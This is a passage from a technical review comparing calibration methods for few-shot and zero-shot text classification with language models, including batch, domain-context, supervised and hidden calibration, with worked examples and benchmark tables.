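On high-bias datasets, GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters did not improve steadily with size, either uncorrected or with contextual calibration (CC), while domain-context calibration (DC) improved all of them. Task instructions helped more than model size did. On the three tweet datasets, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) scored 58.5 uncorrected and 71.9 with DC. Adding a task description to the prompt raised the uncorrected score to 64.1 but lowered the DC score to 68.1, so DC's lead shrank from 13.4 points to 4.0.

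Fei and colleagues also tried DC on the original RoBERTa, a much smaller model that fills in masked words, with no examples in the prompt. DC was best or joint best on 21 of the 24 datasets. Later comparisons were less favourable. Reif and Schwartz found that DC mostly failed to help instruction-tuned models with eight or more examples, and Gundem and colleagues found that it lowered a Qwen model's accuracy on TweetEval-hate from 61.3% to 38.7%.

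### Changing the label names

If domain-label bias comes from associations between words in the texts and the label names, using different label names should avoid it. Fei and colleagues tested this with GPT-J on TweetEval-hate, using three pairs of label names: "neutral" and "hate", "favor" and "against", and the meaningless "X" and "Y".

With the label names "favor"/"against" and "X"/"Y", correcting with in-domain words gave about the same result as correcting with random English words, so these names brought little or no domain-label bias. GPT-J scored higher with them than with "neutral"/"hate" when there was no correction and when CC was used, but after DC "neutral"/"hate" gave the best score. "Favor"/"against" did worse than "X"/"Y", which suggests that label names that seem sensible to a person may not suit a model.

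This result comes from one dataset and one model, but it makes sense. The word "hate" is useful as a label because the model has learned to associate it with certain language, and the same association biases the model towards "hate" on a collection full of that language. Meaningless label names remove both the bias and the useful association. An offset can remove the bias while keeping the differences between texts, so it is probably better to choose informative names and then correct the bias.

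### Is a word's pull bias or evidence?

The words of a text are the only evidence the classifier has about its class, so calling the effect of the vocabulary a bias may seem odd. A tweet containing "#buildthatwall", for example, is presumably more likely to be hateful than one picked at random.

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in tasks meant to test language understanding, no single word should give any information about the label. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader doesn't judge a film review by that word alone. If the word does predict positive reviews, that reflects how people write reviews. The paper models such correlations as the result of selective sampling. Suppose positive and negative texts with "amazing" are equally common at first, but whoever builds the dataset discards each negative one with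 probability r. The positive share of the texts with "amazing" is then 1/(2 − r), or two thirds if r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring the share back to one half.

Gardner and colleagues also showed that trained classifiers learn these correlations. In a test much like DC's, they gave entailment classifiers a single word and no other text. On SNLI, a large entailment dataset, words strongly correlated with a class in the data raised that class's probability by 8 to 15 points more than weakly correlated words did. On RTE the difference was only 2 points.

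But they accept that using "amazing" as a cue helps a practical classifier of film reviews. They object to counting this as understanding, and that objection matters less to someone who only wants the right labels.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that almost every word in a realistic dataset will correlate with some label, so correlation alone can't make a cue illegitimate. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might predict a positive review. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. If 80% of the sentences about pizza in a dataset are positive, "pizza" is informative there, but it may mislead in a dataset whose reviewers dislike pizza. Eisenstein concludes that telling cues like "amazing" from cues like "pizza" takes knowledge of the task.

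DC does not distinguish between words in this way. It subtracts the same offset from every text, so a word that raises the probability of "hate" still does so after the correction, and a tweet that the model scores at 97% "hate" would still pass the 95% threshold in the earlier example. DC removes only the average effect of the task's texts on the prediction. That effect is an error if it overstates how common the class is, but useful evidence if the class really is that common.

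For TweetEval-hate, the way the tweets were collected suggests that most of GPT-J's lean toward "hate" on random words was an error. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019, *SemEval-2019 Task 5*) built the dataset by following the accounts of likely victims, downloading the past tweets of known haters, and searching for keywords including "migrant", "refugee" and "#buildthatwall". A keyword search finds both hateful and harmless tweets containing the same charged words, so those words are much weaker evidence of hate in this dataset than on Twitter as a whole. Only about 10% of the tweets they first annotated were hateful, and they deliberately raised the share for the final dataset. GPT-J's 95% for "hate" on random words is far above both the original share and the 42% in the test set.

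Classifiers trained on labelled tweets had a similar problem. The three best systems in Basile and colleagues' competition all mislabelled the same 569 English tweets, 89% of which were harmless tweets labelled hateful. One was an affectionate tweet about the writer's mother that included a swear word. Fei and colleagues suggest that test designers may contribute to domain-label bias when they make a test harder by choosing harmless texts that look hateful.

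Individual words still bias current models in ways that a single offset can't fix. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four models on HateCheck, a set of template sentences for testing hate-speech classifiers. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on each class, was 95% to 97%. But when only the name of the targeted group was replaced, Hy4's verdict changed on 10.5% of the hateful templates and MiniMax's on 0.9%. The correct label was the same for every group, so this is bias even by Eisenstein's more permissive standard. Raising the threshold for "hate" would reduce false alarms about some groups but miss more hateful sentences about others.

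Words that aren't obviously charged can also bias a model's labels. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models harmless online comments. Every model wrongly flagged a larger share of the comments with offensive terms than of those without, but about half of the comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged as toxic had no offensive terms. Adding a short prefix that suggested a topic also changed how often models flagged harmless comments.

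## Batch calibration: reading the bias from the average over real texts

Random words share a task's vocabulary, but they don't form sentences, and a model may score them differently than real texts. Zhou and colleagues argue that any artificial input, whether "N/A" or a random string, can carry a bias of its own. Their method, batch calibration (BC), uses only the texts to be classified. It averages the model's scores for each label over a batch of these texts and subtracts that average from each text's score for that label.

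The idea is that evidence for a class varies from text to text, while label bias pushes the predictions for every text in the same direction. If the classes are equally common, the evidence should roughly cancel out in the average and leave the bias.

### The calculation

For a batch of M texts x₁ to x_M, the offset for label y is its average score:

b(y) = (1/M) × [ score(y | x₁, C) + … + score(y | x_M, C) ]

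This offset goes into the same rule as before.

For example, a batch might contain 50 positive and 50 negative reviews. The model gives each positive review log-odds of +3 (95% Positive) and each negative review +1 (73% Positive). Both values are above zero, so the uncorrected classifier labels every review Positive and is 50% accurate. The average log-odds are (50 × 3 + 50 × 1) / 100 = 2. Subtracting 2 leaves +1 for the positive reviews and −1 for the negative ones, which raises accuracy to 100%. The model had already ranked the reviews correctly, and averaging gave a good threshold without any labels.

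If the texts arrive over time, the user can update the offset after each small group, or mini-batch. With b_n as the estimate after n mini-batches and b̂ as the average of the newest one, the update is:

b_(n+1) = n/(n+1) × b_n + 1/(n+1) × b̂

The running estimate is the plain average of all the mini-batch averages so far. If the first three mini-batches have average log-odds of 2.4, 1.8 and 1.8, the threshold goes from 2.4 to 2.1 and then to 2.0. A review at +2.2 would be Negative in the first mini-batch and Positive in the third. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues computed the offset once, after the model had scored every test text, so those results don't show how well the running estimate works early on.

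### The average of the logs or the log of the average

The paper describes the correction both as dividing a text's class probabilities by their batch averages and as shifting its log-probabilities by their batch averages, and calls the two equivalent. They give different offsets, because dividing by an average probability means subtracting the logarithm of that average, which is not the same as the average of the logarithms.

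In the example, the average log-probabilities are −0.18 for Positive and −2.18 for Negative, which gives a threshold of 2.00. The average probabilities are 84.2% and 15.8%, which gives a threshold of log(0.842/0.158), or about 1.67. Both thresholds classify the 100 reviews correctly, but a new review at +1.8 would be classified as Negative under the first and Positive under the second.

The paper's notation doesn't settle whether BC averages probabilities or log-probabilities, because it uses p for both. In the implementation notes, including those in the ICLR 2024 version, Zhou and colleagues call the offset a "correction log-probability term", which suggests averaging the logs. Bhatt and Ivanova read the method that way, and Guo and Yuan use the batch's average log-odds, which gives the same threshold. But Gundem and colleagues write BC as division by the average probability.

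The choice can affect accuracy, as three invented batches show. Each has 50 positive and 50 negative texts:

| Log-odds of positive texts | Log-odds of negative texts | Threshold from average logs | Accuracy | Threshold from average probabilities | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all +3 | all +1 | 2.00 | 100% | 1.67 | 100% |
| half +9, half +3 | all +1 | 3.50 | 75% | 1.76 | 100% |
| all +8 | half +4, half 0 | 5.00 | 100% | 1.90 | 75% |

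Log-odds have no upper limit, so in the second batch the very confident texts at +9 raise the average log-odds above the other positive texts. Those texts barely affect the average probability, because probabilities can't exceed 1. In the third batch the model favours Positive so strongly that nearly all the average probability of Negative comes from the texts at 0. This lowers the threshold based on average probability to 1.90, below the other negative texts. Neither average is always better, so anyone comparing calibration methods should state which one they used.

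### Rotation, shift and log space

On a plot of two labels' scores, p₀ and p₁, dividing the scores rotates the boundary between the classes, while subtracting from them shifts it. Zhou and colleagues classify CC as a rotation, with the boundary at p₀ = αp₁, and DC and BC as shifts, with the boundary at p₀ = p₁ + α.

This difference disappears on a logarithmic scale. Fei and colleagues' DC in fact divides probabilities, as CC does, which subtracts a constant from the log-probabilities. BC subtracts from the log-probabilities directly. All three methods therefore shift the boundary without rotating it when the axes are log-probabilities.

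Prototypical calibration, which Han and colleagues proposed in 2022, differs from these methods in the shape of its decision boundary. It fits a bell-shaped cluster to the label scores of each class, so the boundary between two classes can curve. Zhou and colleagues found this method unstable and prone to overfitting, so they chose a straight boundary for BC.

### Prior matching, a close relative

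Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, also use unlabelled real texts, but for prompts with no examples. In their method, called prior matching, they multiply each label's probability by a weight and rescale the results to sum to one. They search for the weights that make each class's average probability over these texts equal its true share, or an equal share if the user has no reason to expect unequal classes.

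BC doesn't guarantee this balance. In the first batch above, dividing by the average probabilities and rescaling leaves an average of 56% for Positive, because the rescaling changes the averages. Prior matching keeps adjusting until the average is 50%, which puts the threshold at 2.00. For the second and third batches, it gives thresholds of 2.47 and 5.62, which classify every text correctly.

Liusie and colleagues also show how their weights relate to BC and CC. Approximating the average of a ratio by the ratio of the averages makes each label's weight one divided by its average probability, which is the probability version of BC. Replacing that average with the model's output on an empty text gives a correction very close to CC. On this view, BC and CC are successively rougher ways of making the average prediction even across labels.

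They tested this on FlanT5, a family of instruction-tuned models, with six templates per task and 25 pairs of label names, or 64 triplets for entailment. The table gives mean accuracy in percent and the standard deviation across these prompts. The last column is an upper bound, since it uses the true labels to find the best weights.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | Empty text | Prior matching | Best weights |
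|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-large, film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 78.8 ± 14.0 | 89.1 ± 3.8 | 90.9 ± 1.6 | 91.2 ± 1.5 |
| FlanT5-large, entailment (SNLI) | 45.2 ± 13.7 | 75.2 ± 10.4 | 78.5 ± 9.3 | 79.4 ± 8.2 |
| FlanT5-large, paraphrase (QQP) | 65.4 ± 14.0 | 77.4 ± 6.6 | 79.1 ± 2.4 | 82.3 ± 2.8 |
| FlanT5-base, entailment (SNLI) | 37.4 ± 6.1 | 41.8 ± 3.8 | 44.7 ± 6.3 | 47.6 ± 5.9 |
| FlanT5-base, paraphrase (QQP) | 52.5 ± 11.4 | 53.9 ± 10.2 | 58.5 ± 5.5 | 65.3 ± 2.9 |

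With the large model, prior matching came within about a point of the upper bound on five of the six tasks. The gain on SNLI was large partly because the uncorrected model rarely chose the neutral class. These results are good evidence that one can estimate a nearly optimal offset from real texts without labels. But Liusie and colleagues note that FlanT5 was trained on similar tasks, so it may rank texts unusually well.

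The smaller model's ranking is worse. On SNLI, which has three classes, even the best weights reached only 47.6%, so a better estimate of the offset could not have helped much. On QQP, prior matching fell 6.8 points short of the best weights, so the estimate was part of the problem.

### How many texts the average needs

Zhou and colleagues varied the number of unlabelled texts used for calibration on PaLM 2-S, the small version of a Google model from 2023. BC performed well with about 10 texts, while prototypical calibration needed more than 500 to become stable. This difference is plausible because BC estimates only one average per label, while prototypical calibration has to learn the position and shape of every cluster.

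The worked example shows why a small batch can be enough. The average of ten reviews falls between +1 and +3 as long as the batch includes at least one review of each class, and any threshold in that range classifies every review correctly. Real classes overlap, so errors in the average cause more misclassifications. A batch needs at least two texts, because the average of a single text is its own score and all the labels tie.

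Bhatt and Ivanova similarly found that larger calibration sets improved accuracy only slightly for RBCorr, their own correction, which also subtracts average log-probabilities. They tried sets of 20 to 1,000 questions, drawing 100 random sets of each size and averaging the results over 12 models, and settled on 100 questions. But RBCorr uses labels to draw the same number of questions from each class. A small unlabelled batch can easily contain more of one class than another, so BC probably needs somewhat more texts for an equally stable offset.

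### Changing the prompt on RTE

If BC removes the bias that a prompt causes, accuracy should depend less on how the user writes the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the entailment task RTE with PaLM 2-S by changing one part of the prompt at a time.

Batch calibration performed about equally well with different examples in the prompt, and reordering four examples had little effect on it. An uncorrected prompt can still do well if the user finds a good order, but finding one normally takes labelled texts.

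The largest gains came from changing the label names:

| Label names | Uncorrected accuracy | With BC |
|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 81.2% | 84.1% |
| true / false | 76.9% | 83.4% |
| correct / incorrect | 74.0% | 83.4% |
| positive / negative | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| good / bad | 67.5% | 78.0% |
| great / terrible | 69.0% | 70.0% |
| it was true / it was false | 71.5% | 82.7% |
| thumbs-up / thumbs-down emoji | 68.6% | 82.7% |
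| emoji of a man gesturing OK / no | 65.3% | 83.8% |
| check-mark / cross-mark emoji | 66.4% | 83.8% |

The average rose from 71.4% to 81.2%. With BC, all three emoji pairs did nearly as well as "yes" and "no", so the model must have ranked the texts well with these odd labels, and only its threshold was wrong. The exception is "great" and "terrible", which gained only a point. Either the model ranked the texts poorly with these labels, or the batch average missed the best threshold.

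The results for templates are less impressive. In Zhou and colleagues' figures, accuracy rose for six of the ten templates, didn't change for two and fell for two, although they report consistent improvement. Average accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.8%, and the gap between the best and worst templates hardly changed, from 7.6 points to 7.2. With 277 test texts, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 2.3 points, so many of the differences could be noise. Replacing "Answer" with "Label" in the default template still raised BC's accuracy from 84.1% to 88.1%, so BC doesn't remove the need for a good template.

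### A test on Llama models

Bhatt and Ivanova independently tested BC on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instruction-tuned. They used ten datasets of yes-or-no, entailment and four-choice questions. Each dataset had equally common classes, and each prompt contained two examples. BC was more accurate than CC in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Its main advantage was that it never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points, while CC lowered it by up to 14.0.

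The gains varied a lot between tasks. On bAbI, a set of simple reading questions, BC raised the base model's accuracy by 26.5 points, compared with 11.8 for CC. On SNLI, BC raised it by 4.3 points and CC by 11.7. BC changed little on the four-choice exam questions, where the uncorrected answers were already fairly balanced.

BC also left more bias than RBCorr in 15 of the 20 combinations, with bias measured as the distance between the predicted class shares and an even split. One likely reason is that RBCorr uses a calibration set with equal numbers from each class. Another is that BC, as Bhatt and Ivanova describe it, updates its offset as texts arrive, so the earliest texts get an offset based on only a few others.

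### Costs

BC needs no extra model calls. Classifying 300 texts with one prompt takes 300 calls, compared with 303 for CC and 320 for DC, and the averaging takes almost no compute. Like the other methods, BC needs the label probabilities.

The main drawback of batch calibration is that it needs a batch. A text's label depends on the other texts in the batch, so a review with log-odds of +1.8 is labelled Negative if the batch average is 2.0 and Positive if it is 1.5. This can be awkward when decisions must be repeatable or texts arrive one at a time. Users can avoid these problems by estimating the offset from an initial batch and keeping it fixed, as long as later texts are similar.

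However, a fixed offset is unlikely to keep working if the prompt or model changes. Bhatt and Ivanova applied the offsets RBCorr had found in one setting to another, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 10% of transfers between prompt formats succeeded, along with 10% between models and 22% between datasets.

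## The case that one constant per class is not enough

CC, DC and BC get their offsets from different inputs, but all three move the thresholds between labels without changing the order of the texts. Gundem and colleagues argue that moving the thresholds can't help when the model has the order wrong. Their alternative, supervised calibration (SC), multiplies the log-odds by a slope as well as adding an offset, and learns both from the labelled examples in the prompt.

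### Two parts of the error

Choose one class as a reference and call it class 0. For a text x, let m_c(x) be the model's log-odds for class c against class 0, and L_c(x) the true log-odds. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given a text is proportional to how common the class is times how likely the text is within that class. Gundem and colleagues apply the rule to both the model and the truth, which splits the gap between them into two shifts:

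L_c(x) = m_c(x) + label-marginal shift + class-conditional shift

label-marginal shift = log [P\*(c) / P\*(0)] − log [P_M(c | C) / P_M(0 | C)]

class-conditional shift = log [P\*(x | c) / P\*(x | 0)] − log [P_M(x | c, C) / P_M(x | 0, C)]

P\* stands for the true probabilities and P_M for the model's. The label-marginal shift compares a class's true frequency with the probability the model assigns it before seeing the text. This shift is the same for every text, so an offset can remove it. The class-conditional shift compares how strongly the text actually supports a class with how strongly the model takes it to support that class. For example, a model that fails to detect sarcasm needs a large correction on a sarcastic review and almost none on a plain one, so no single constant can correct both.

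The offsets in CC, DC and BC can remove any part of the class-conditional shift that is the same for all texts, which probably includes the domain-label bias that Fei and colleagues described. The objection therefore applies only to the part that varies from text to text, and this analysis's conclusion that the three methods are correct only if there is no class-conditional shift is a little too strict.

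SC approximates the true log-odds with a straight line for each class:

L_c(x) ≈ w_c × m_c(x) + b_c

Here b_c is added, whereas earlier formulas subtracted the offsets. Setting every slope w_c to 1 gives the offset methods, and also setting every b_c to 0 gives the uncorrected model. The slope is still a crude remedy for the class-conditional shift, because SC corrects a sarcastic and a sincere review by the same amount if they have the same log-odds.

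### When the model ranks texts backwards

Suppose a model gives the 50 positive reviews in a batch log-odds of +1 for Positive and the 50 negative reviews +3, so it favours Positive more strongly for the negative reviews. A threshold below 1 or above 3 gives every review the same label, for 50% accuracy. A threshold between 1 and 3 gets every review wrong. BC would choose 2, which assigns each label to half the reviews but lowers accuracy from 50% to 0%.

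A slope of −1 and an offset of 2 turn the scores into +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, which raises accuracy to 100%. But finding that slope requires labels, because an unlabeled batch with half its scores at +1 and half at +3 looks the same whichever half is positive.

With two classes, the only thing a slope can do that an offset can't is reverse the order. If w is positive, the rule w × m + b > 0 is the same as m > −b/w, a threshold that an offset alone could set.

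With three or more classes, positive slopes matter too. Suppose one text has log-odds of 2 for class A and 3 for class B, and a second text has 0.5 and 1.5. B leads by 1 in both, so any pair of offsets that changes the winner for one text also changes it for the other. With slopes of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, the first text's scores become 2 and 1.5, so its label changes to A. The second text's scores become 0.5 and 0.75, so its label remains B.

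### How supervised calibration works

SC needs no labelled texts beyond the k examples already in the prompt. It reuses them as follows:

1. Choose a number i smaller than k, and build a shorter prompt from i of the examples in some order.
2. Use this sub-prompt to score the examples left out, and record their log-odds next to their known labels.
3. Repeat with other selections and orders. With four examples and i = 2, there are 12 ordered sub-prompts that each leave out two examples, which gives 24 scored texts.
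4. Fit a slope and an offset for every class except the reference by logistic regression, which looks for the values that make the known labels most probable.
5. Regularise the fit, meaning restrict it so that it doesn't follow accidents of a few examples. One penalty applies when the corrected prediction for a text changes with the sub-prompt. A separate limit, called a trust region, keeps the correction close to the model's own answers.
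6. Do this for several values of i. To classify a new text, score it with several sub-prompts of each size, correct each result and average the probabilities.

The trust region limits the angle between the pair (b, w) and the pair (0, 1), which represents no correction. With two classes, the limit depends on the model's accuracy on the held-out examples. It is 20° for accuracy of at least 90%, 45° for 70% to 90%, and 90° for 50% to 70%. Below 50% there is no limit. The threshold can move by at most 0.36 in log-odds at 20°, and by at most 1 at 45°. SC can therefore reverse the order in a two-class task only if the model got most of the held-out examples wrong. The rule is sensible, but four examples give only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy.

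### Scores beside CC, DC and BC

Gundem and colleagues compared the methods on nine datasets, four with two classes and five with more. They used three instruction-tuned models: Qwen2-7B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Prompts had 4, 8 or 16 examples, and they drew each set five times and tested it on 256 texts. With four examples they left out SST-5 and TREC, which have more than four classes. The table gives averages over the models and datasets:

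| Examples | Measure | Uncorrected | CC | DC | BC | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Macro-F1 | 64.4 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 68.3 | 70.9 |
| 4 | Accuracy | 72.6 | 68.4 | 68.9 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| 8 | Macro-F1 | 56.6 | 53.7 | 52.8 | 60.5 | 70.4 |
| 8 | Accuracy | 65.1 | 62.2 | 61.6 | 67.2 | 73.2 |
| 16 | Macro-F1 | 57.3 | 53.9 | 53.6 | 61.4 | 70.4 |
| 16 | Accuracy | 65.8 | 62.5 | 62.3 | 68.0 | 72.9 |

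SC had the highest average macro-F1 for every model and every number of examples. It also had the highest average accuracy with 8 and 16 examples. With four, BC was more accurate on Qwen2 and Llama-2, and the uncorrected model was more accurate on Mistral.

With eight examples, SC led BC by about 2 points of macro-F1 on the two-class tasks and by 16 on the tasks with more classes. This fits the geometry, since a positive slope can help only when there are more than two classes.

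However, the offset methods did suspiciously badly in this comparison. On TweetEval-Hate, CC and DC each gave every tweet the same label with all three models. Gundem and colleagues used the label names "non-hate" and "hate". When Fei and colleagues tested DC on the same dataset with "neutral" and "hate", it nearly doubled GPT-J's score. On TweetEval-Emotion, which has four classes, BC cut Llama-2's macro-F1 from 68.7 to 33.6 with eight examples. That is hard to explain, because dividing by average probabilities should help neglected classes. SC scored 66.8, slightly worse than no correction. SC's lead might well be smaller with other label names or another implementation of BC.

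SC also averages over many sub-prompts, while each offset method used a single prompt. Gundem and colleagues found that more sub-prompts generally raised SC's scores. Comparing SC with their variant that fixes the slope at 1 is a fairer test of the slope. On Subj, a two-class task of judging whether a sentence is subjective, the variant beat CC, DC and BC with Mistral, and full SC beat the variant. So at least part of SC's advantage over the offset methods there doesn't come from the slope.

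Gundem and colleagues also present a result on the larger Llama-2-13B as evidence that SC scales well. On AG News with four examples, SC's accuracy was 78.1% on the 7B model and 88.1% on the 13B. But the uncorrected accuracy also rose, from 82.6% to 87.2%, so SC went from 4.5 points worse than no correction to 0.9 points better.

### Film reviews in five grades

The best evidence for a slope comes from SST-5, which sorts sentences from film reviews into five grades. Gundem and colleagues named the grades "terrible", "bad", "neutral", "good" and "great". With eight examples, Qwen2's accuracy was 24% uncorrected and 44% with SC. They report 25% for the offset methods, but their detailed results give 24.3% for all three. The variant with the slope fixed at 1 scored lower, at 22.3%, so the improvement can't come from averaging over sub-prompts.

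SC learned an average slope of −0.19 and an offset of −1.29 for "bad" against "terrible". Gundem and colleagues describe this as reversing the decision boundary. Taken at face value, these averages mean that SC picks "bad" over "terrible" only if the model gives "terrible" nearly 900 times the probability of "bad". A slope this close to zero suggests that the model's preference between the two labels was of little use and that SC learned to give it little weight.

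The other two models did just as badly on SST-5 without correction, but offsets helped them a lot. The table gives accuracy, then macro-F1, with eight examples:

| Model | Uncorrected | CC | DC | BC | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 24.3 / 15.7 | 24.3 / 15.5 | 24.3 / 15.4 | 24.3 / 15.5 | 43.5 / 41.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.1 / 15.8 | 50.1 / 30.6 | 48.6 / 30.9 | 31.5 / 23.5 | 45.9 / 42.8 |
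| Mistral-7B | 23.1 / 14.7 | 54.2 / 28.2 | 54.1 / 31.2 | 34.9 / 24.8 | 48.5 / 45.4 |

CC more than doubled the accuracy of Llama-2 and Mistral and was more accurate than SC on both models. But SC had much better macro-F1, so it treated the five grades more evenly. A very low score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model needs a slope.

Even for Qwen2, some offset might have worked. Unlike Zhao and colleagues on AG News, Gundem and colleagues did not search for the most accurate offsets. They also used the version of BC that averages probabilities, which can miss a good threshold when the model is very confident. Still, four ways of choosing an offset failed on Qwen2, while SC succeeded.

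### Do the extra parameters cost too much?

The main objection to SC is that it has to estimate more parameters from very little data. With n classes, it fits 2(n − 1) numbers, twice as many as an offset method. Gundem and colleagues acknowledge this. In their analysis, the expected excess error has one part that depends on how well the best possible correction fits the truth, and a second that grows with √(p/N), for p fitted numbers and N labelled texts. Adding slopes can only improve the fit, but doubling p makes the second part about 1.4 times as large.

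In practice the disadvantage is probably larger, because the formula assumes independent texts. The 24 scored texts in the earlier example all come from the same four examples, and Gundem and colleagues leave the effect of this dependence to future work. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) similarly criticise methods that fit a correction to a prompt's own examples as if the predictions on them were independent. BC avoids the problem by estimating its offsets from unlabelled texts, which are easier to get, and used 128 of them in this comparison.

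The results confirm that SC is less stable than BC. Averaged over models and datasets, the standard deviation of its macro-F1 across draws of examples was 7.5 points with four examples and 5.0 with eight, compared with 2.4 and 2.0 for BC.

In the worst case, SC seems to have reversed a correct ranking of the texts. On TweetEval-Hate with four examples, Mistral's accuracy was 56.9% uncorrected, 62.3% with BC and 42.3% with SC, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points for SC. Giving every tweet the less common label would have scored 38.7%. Given its mean and standard deviation, SC must have scored below 38.7% on at least one draw. No threshold can score that low if the model ranks the texts better than chance.

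Regularisation helps. In one test, SC without either restriction lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 72.9%, but with both restrictions it raised accuracy to 78.8%. The variance is a serious problem with four examples, but with eight or more, the gain in average macro-F1 was much larger than the added spread.

A few more labelled texts may be a better solution. Abbas and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL with ten labelled texts beyond the four or eight in the prompt. Using the ten to fit a correction worked better than adding them to the prompt, whether or not CC was applied to the longer prompt, in all six comparisons. This is surprising for TREC, where the correction had 42 free parameters, but its lead there over the longer prompt with CC was only 0.8 to 2.4 points.

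Fitting a plain offset to labelled texts can also make it unstable. In *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023) fitted offsets by logistic regression with the slope fixed at 1. On DBPedia, which has 14 classes, this did worse than no correction when they had fewer than 80 labelled texts, because that was too few to estimate the class shares well. Ignoring the labels and assuming that all classes were equally common worked better.

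With 600 labelled texts, adding a slope consistently improved on offsets alone. But Estienne and colleagues used one slope for all classes, and offsets alone can produce any set of labels that offsets with a single positive slope can. The gain in accuracy must therefore have come from finding better offsets.

SC is also slow. With eight examples, an offset method took about 11 seconds to classify 256 texts. SC took 43 seconds with one sub-prompt per size and 260 seconds with six, after 490 seconds of fitting. The main experiments used 24 sub-prompts per size, which would take about 17 minutes at the same rate. Gundem and colleagues suggest using only the best size when time is short, and report that this keeps most of the gain. A single sub-prompt of five examples took 10.6 seconds, after 205 seconds of fitting.

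### Better offsets from labelled questions

Bhatt and Ivanova's RBCorr, published in February 2026, is on the cautious side of this trade-off. It still applies only an offset, and it uses the labels of its roughly 100 calibration questions only to balance the classes. It never compares the model's answers with those labels, so it can't detect a reversed order, even though it has the data to do so.

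Bhatt and Ivanova tested RBCorr on 12 models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama-3.1 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On average over the ten datasets, it reduced the bias of every model and either raised accuracy or left it about the same. In a comparison on two Llama-3.1-8B models, RBCorr raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points, batch calibration by 3.9 and contextual calibration by 1.1. RBCorr's labelled questions therefore added only 0.4 points over batch calibration.

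### Clusters instead of a line

Prototypical calibration needs no labels beyond those in the prompt, but it needs a small set of unlabelled texts from the task. In *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2022), the method matches its bell-shaped clusters to labels so that, as far as possible, each cluster gets a label the model favours for texts in that cluster. The fit depends on its starting point, so Han and colleagues repeated it 100 times and kept the one whose clusters best matched the labels. A new text gets the label of the cluster most likely to produce its scores.

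Clusters allow curved boundaries, which neither an offset nor a slope can produce, but matching clusters to labels relies on the model's scores. In the reversed example above, the matching would label the cluster at +3 Positive and get every review wrong, just as BC does.

Across nine datasets and five models with 0.8 to 176 billion parameters, prototypical calibration was on average 13 points more accurate than no correction and 6 points more accurate than CC. With eight examples on AG News, GPT-2 XL's accuracy was 42.9% uncorrected, 55.9% with CC and 75.5% with prototypical calibration. The method lowered accuracy in some cases, such as DBPedia with eight examples, where the largest model, Bloom, fell from 88.4% to 85.1%.

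### Information that never reaches the label scores

All the methods so far use only the label scores, so they miss anything the model has computed that those scores don't reflect. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) measured how much this matters by asking Qwen3.5 models whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown. On one synthetic logic test, the 9B model answered "unknown" to 999 of 1,000 questions.

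Yan and colleagues then chose two offsets that balanced the predicted shares on unlabelled questions, and accuracy rose from 33% to 60%. Across their tests on Qwen3.5 models, as few as 25 unlabelled questions raised accuracy by 9 to 34 points. This supports the offset methods, as does Guo and Yuan's finding that BC restored accuracy in 36 of 45 collapsed classifiers. However, on the test where the offsets reached 60%, a simple classifier trained on the 9B model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes its next token, reached 83%, so the offsets had recovered only about half of the missing accuracy.

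Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) proposed hidden calibration, which uses the hidden state directly. It needs labelled texts, 16 per class in the main tests. The user places each text in a normal few-shot prompt, records the hidden state at the last token, and averages the states within each class to get that class's central point. A new text gets the label of the central point nearest its own hidden state.

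Cho and colleagues argue that label scores discard useful information because each score measures the hidden state only along the direction of that label's word. In their plot of OPT-2.7B's hidden states for restaurant reviews, positive and negative reviews overlapped heavily along the direction that separates the words "positive" and "negative", but a line in another direction separated them much better. Moving the threshold, or even swapping which side counts as positive, can't separate the overlapping reviews.

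As the number of examples in the prompt grew, the overlap between classes stayed high for the label scores but fell for hidden calibration, so the examples improved the hidden states in a way that the label scores did not reflect. Across ten datasets and six models of up to 34 billion parameters, hidden calibration improved macro-F1 by about 20% over the strongest of the alternatives, which included CC, DC and BC. In a test on OPT-2.7B, one labelled text per class was enough for it to beat the other methods. Hidden calibration requires access to the model's hidden states, so it cannot be used with models available only through a provider's interface.

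## Is a placeholder text neutral? Single texts and pairs of texts

Many users can see a model's label scores but not its hidden states, and have no spare labelled texts. They mostly have to choose between CC, DC and BC, which use different inputs to measure the bias. CC and DC need an artificial text that an unbiased model would score evenly. BC doesn't, so it has an advantage when a neutral placeholder is hard to find.

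### Choosing a placeholder

Zhao and colleagues compared eight placeholders and one combination of three. They used SST-2 with one example in the prompt and AG News with none. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Placeholder | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |
| Random letters | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| Average of "N/A", "MASK" and the empty text | 79.0 | 66.5 |
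| Random letters and digits | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| "MASK" in square brackets | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
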